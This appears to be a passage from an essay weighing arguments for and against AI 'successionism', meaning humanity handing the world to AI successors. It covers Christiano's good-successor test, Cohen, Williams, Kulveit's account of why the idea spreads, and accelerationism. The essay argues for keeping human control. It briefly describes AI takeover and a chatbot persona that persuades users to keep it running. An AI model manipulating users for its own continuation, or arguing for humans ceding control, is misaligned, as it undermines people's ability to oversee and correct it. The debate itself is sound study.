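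Whether such a world would be better than ours also depends on how one adds up lives. If 8.2 billion people have lives worth 50 each, their total is 410 billion. A trillion AIs with lives barely worth living, at one each, would have a total of a trillion. The philosopher Derek Parfit used the name "Repugnant Conclusion" for the claim that enough lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller number of excellent ones. Hanson is more willing than most to accept large numbers of hard lives. Someone who rejects the Repugnant Conclusion could think that every AI in the competitive world had a life worth living and still regard the loss of humanity as a disaster.

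Carlsmith concludes that a world of totally unrestrained competition might be so bad that people shouldn't simply let it happen. That seems right even if his hopes for it are as likely to come true as his fears, because the result may be impossible to undo.

### When an unaligned AI would be a good successor

In a 2018 essay, Christiano asks which AIs people should be willing to lose control to. He separates two questions that are easy to confuse: whether an AI deserves moral concern, and whether the world would be good if the AI got what it wanted. For example, it would be wrong to torture a cruel emperor because he can suffer, but his ability to suffer is not a reason to give him an empire.

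Christiano calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 90% chance of an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If a future with an aligned AI is worth 100 and extinction is worth zero, the gamble is worth 90, so a good successor must produce a future worth more than 90. Christiano guessed that unaligned AIs flourishing on their own terms would recover about a quarter of what people would lose by failing to align them. On this scale, a future with the average unaligned AI would be worth about 25. He was very unsure, and said more thought might move his estimate to zero or above 90%.

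Christiano does think some unaligned AIs would pass. In one example, people rerun evolution inside a computer until it produces a civilisation like ours, and then hand over the real world. Its members wouldn't share all our preferences, but they would be about as likely as we are to be decent. People could even check first whether that civilisation would do the same for somebody else. Christiano finds the golden rule compelling, and thinks it may apply to aliens, including those that people create. He admits that the method is hopelessly impractical, but it suggests that an origin much like our own might make a successor trustworthy, and an AI that a company trained to sell things has a very different origin.

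Barnett is more optimistic about ordinary AIs. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he argues that people assume unaligned AIs would create little of value because they picture a machine that makes paperclips, and that an AI trained on human writing might have much richer aims. The criticism of that stereotype is fair, but the automated PepsiCo would also have learned from human writing, so such training may not be enough to give an AI richer aims.

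Even if people knew how to build an unaligned AI that was probably a good successor, Christiano would prefer an aligned one. An aligned AI lets people keep thinking and hand over the world later if that turns out to be right, whereas they couldn't take it back from a bad successor.

### What people could refuse

Even if the successors were conscious, happy and good, that would not cancel the claims of existing people. A surgeon may not kill a healthy patient and use the organs to save five others, although five lives are worth more than one. The case for replacing people by force is weaker than the surgeon's, because the five patients already exist and will die without help, whereas nobody wrongs an AI by never creating it.

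Shiller's version is much easier to defend than one that takes people's food or land, because having fewer children is very different from killing people. But a gradual ending could still make people much worse off. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that much of what people do would seem pointless if they knew humanity would soon end, even if they lived out their own lives in comfort. If he is right, Shiller's condition that replacement do little harm to existing people is hard to meet.

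In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher argues that creating artificial beings could make human lives more meaningful, partly because humanlike lives would then continue after ours. This would help some people more than others. A mathematician might be happy for an AI to finish her proof, but someone searching for a cure for a human disease would find little comfort in successors that could never catch it.

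Replacing humanity may also involve a loss that no gain elsewhere makes up for. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that when something valuable exists, people have a reason to keep *that thing*, not just to keep as much value as possible. A museum shouldn't burn a good painting to make room for a slightly better one. A reader replying to *Alignment and succession* would replace many poor forests with one wonderful new forest, but not all the forests on Earth, because variety is valuable too. Cohen's argument gives people a reason to keep humanity even if AIs were more varied than humans, so Shiller's reply about diversity doesn't answer it. But other reasons can outweigh this one, as Cohen accepted.

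### Partiality and prejudice

In 2015, according to Vox, Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of speciesism because Musk didn't want digital minds to take over. Speciesism means giving one's own species special treatment without good reason, as racists do with their race. The charge is serious because people have justified mistreating animals and one another by appealing to what is natural or to their own kind.

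In *Why I am not a successionist*, Nina Panickssery agrees that it would be hard to justify a theory of value that required biological humans. But she opposes succession because she prefers her own kind, just as she prefers her family to random people with similar traits, and she says biology has given her this preference. The comparison with families is a better argument than the appeal to biology, since people may also inherit a tendency to distrust strangers, and inheriting that tendency wouldn't justify it.

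The philosopher Bernard Williams defended a similar loyalty in his essay *The Human Prejudice*. He imagined wise and well-meaning aliens who come to Earth and conclude that the world would be better without humans. Williams thought that a human who heard their arguments could reasonably ask which side he was on. A person can take humanity's side without believing that humans are the most important beings in the universe.

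A mother who spends her savings on her son's education instead of a cleverer stranger's is partial, but not prejudiced. She would be prejudiced if she thought the stranger's pain mattered less, and unjust if she stole the stranger's savings. By the same reasoning, people may decline to create successors and may keep a fair share of the world for themselves and their descendants, but they may not torture conscious AIs or pretend that such AIs don't matter.

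Partiality towards humans becomes a weaker defence once conscious AIs exist. An employer who hires only people of his own race wrongs the other applicants, even if he says he only loves his own kind. Bradley and Saad (2024) argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that if AIs deserve moral concern, it would be extremely difficult to avoid both mistreating them and letting them threaten people. For example, if an AI minds doing what it is told, the controls that keep people safe may wrong it. This is the most serious argument for succession, because permanent human control over a vast population of conscious beings might be a great injustice. But it is a reason to share the world with such AIs, or not to create them yet, rather than a reason for humans to die out.

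### Why the idea spreads

Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) argues that people come to believe AIs should replace humanity because the belief relieves discomfort, whether or not replacement would be good. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, but they want to think of themselves as good. Others are sad at the thought of becoming obsolete, or don't want to be on the losing side of history. Believing that replacing humanity would be noble lets the builders see themselves as heroes and gives the others a reason not to grieve.

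Kulveit lists older ideas that can lead people to accept replacement by AIs, including contempt for humanity, the fight against racism, the view of AIs as humanity's children, and the belief that history has a direction. He adds that AIs can now spread these ideas themselves. A chatbot persona that claims to be conscious and forms a bond with its user may persuade the user to keep it running and recommend it to others.

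Explaining why an idea spreads does not refute it. People have obvious motives for believing that humans are irreplaceable, for example, and that belief may still be true. Kulveit thinks successionism is false and dangerous, but his main argument is mostly not about whether it is true. His account does, however, make other people's agreement weaker evidence for successionism. If half the staff of an AI company came to favour succession, that would be weaker evidence than if half the nurses in a hospital did, because the nurses have less to gain from believing it.

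He also makes separate, direct objections to succession, and some are strong. People and their institutions could become much wiser before making an irreversible choice. Successionists often defend the modest claim that *some* handover might one day be good, then write as if it supported the handover that is likely to happen. Most people want their children to inherit the future, so succession would probably need force or trickery.

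Surveys give this last point some support. Jacy Reese Anthis, Janet Pauketat and colleagues surveyed Americans in 2021 and 2023 and found that 71% thought sentient AIs (those that can feel) would deserve respect, and 38% supported legal rights for them. But 69% wanted to ban sentient AI, and 63% AI smarter than humans. These questions weren't about extinction, and support for a ban may be shallow. Still, the answers suggest that many people who would treat such AIs decently don't want anyone to create them, which is the position that follows from partiality without prejudice.

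### Competition or choice

One group of successionists does support free competition. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist, founded effective accelerationism, a movement whose aim, according to Vox, is to develop advanced AI as fast as possible, even at humanity's expense. Verdon argues from physics that the universe favours arrangements of matter that capture more energy, and he wants to help this process along. But even if the physics is right, "favours" here only means "makes more probable", and capturing energy doesn't make something good, since a tumour does it too. An AI's ability to win therefore doesn't show that it deserves to, unless winning is good in itself.

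Hanson's view supports competition somewhat better, because he tolerates strange and hard-working descendants and so would accept many more of its possible results than most people would. The other arguments count against competition. Shiller's argument depends on designers choosing minds for their well-being and leaving out cruelty. Competition instead favors whatever works best, and an AI's well-being matters to its owner only if it affects the work. Shiller also requires that nobody use force and that existing people lose little, but AIs could outbid people for land until some could no longer afford food, and those people would not have chosen to make way for AIs.

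Faggella has said that, if anything, his group wants to slow AI down to make sure it goes in the right direction. A calculation Bostrom made in 2003 supports this. He found that if all that matters is how much good the future contains, reducing the risk of losing humanity's future by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, which is only 1% of a billion. A successionist who expects AIs to flourish for a billion years can therefore accept a delay of a few centuries to find out whether they are conscious, what they want and whether people agree to make way for them.

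Under free competition, nobody could wait those centuries. A company that waited to learn whether its AIs were conscious would lose to one that sold them untested. Anyone who wants only worthy successors therefore needs limits on competition at least until people can recognise a worthy successor, and needs people to keep enough control to reject other AIs.
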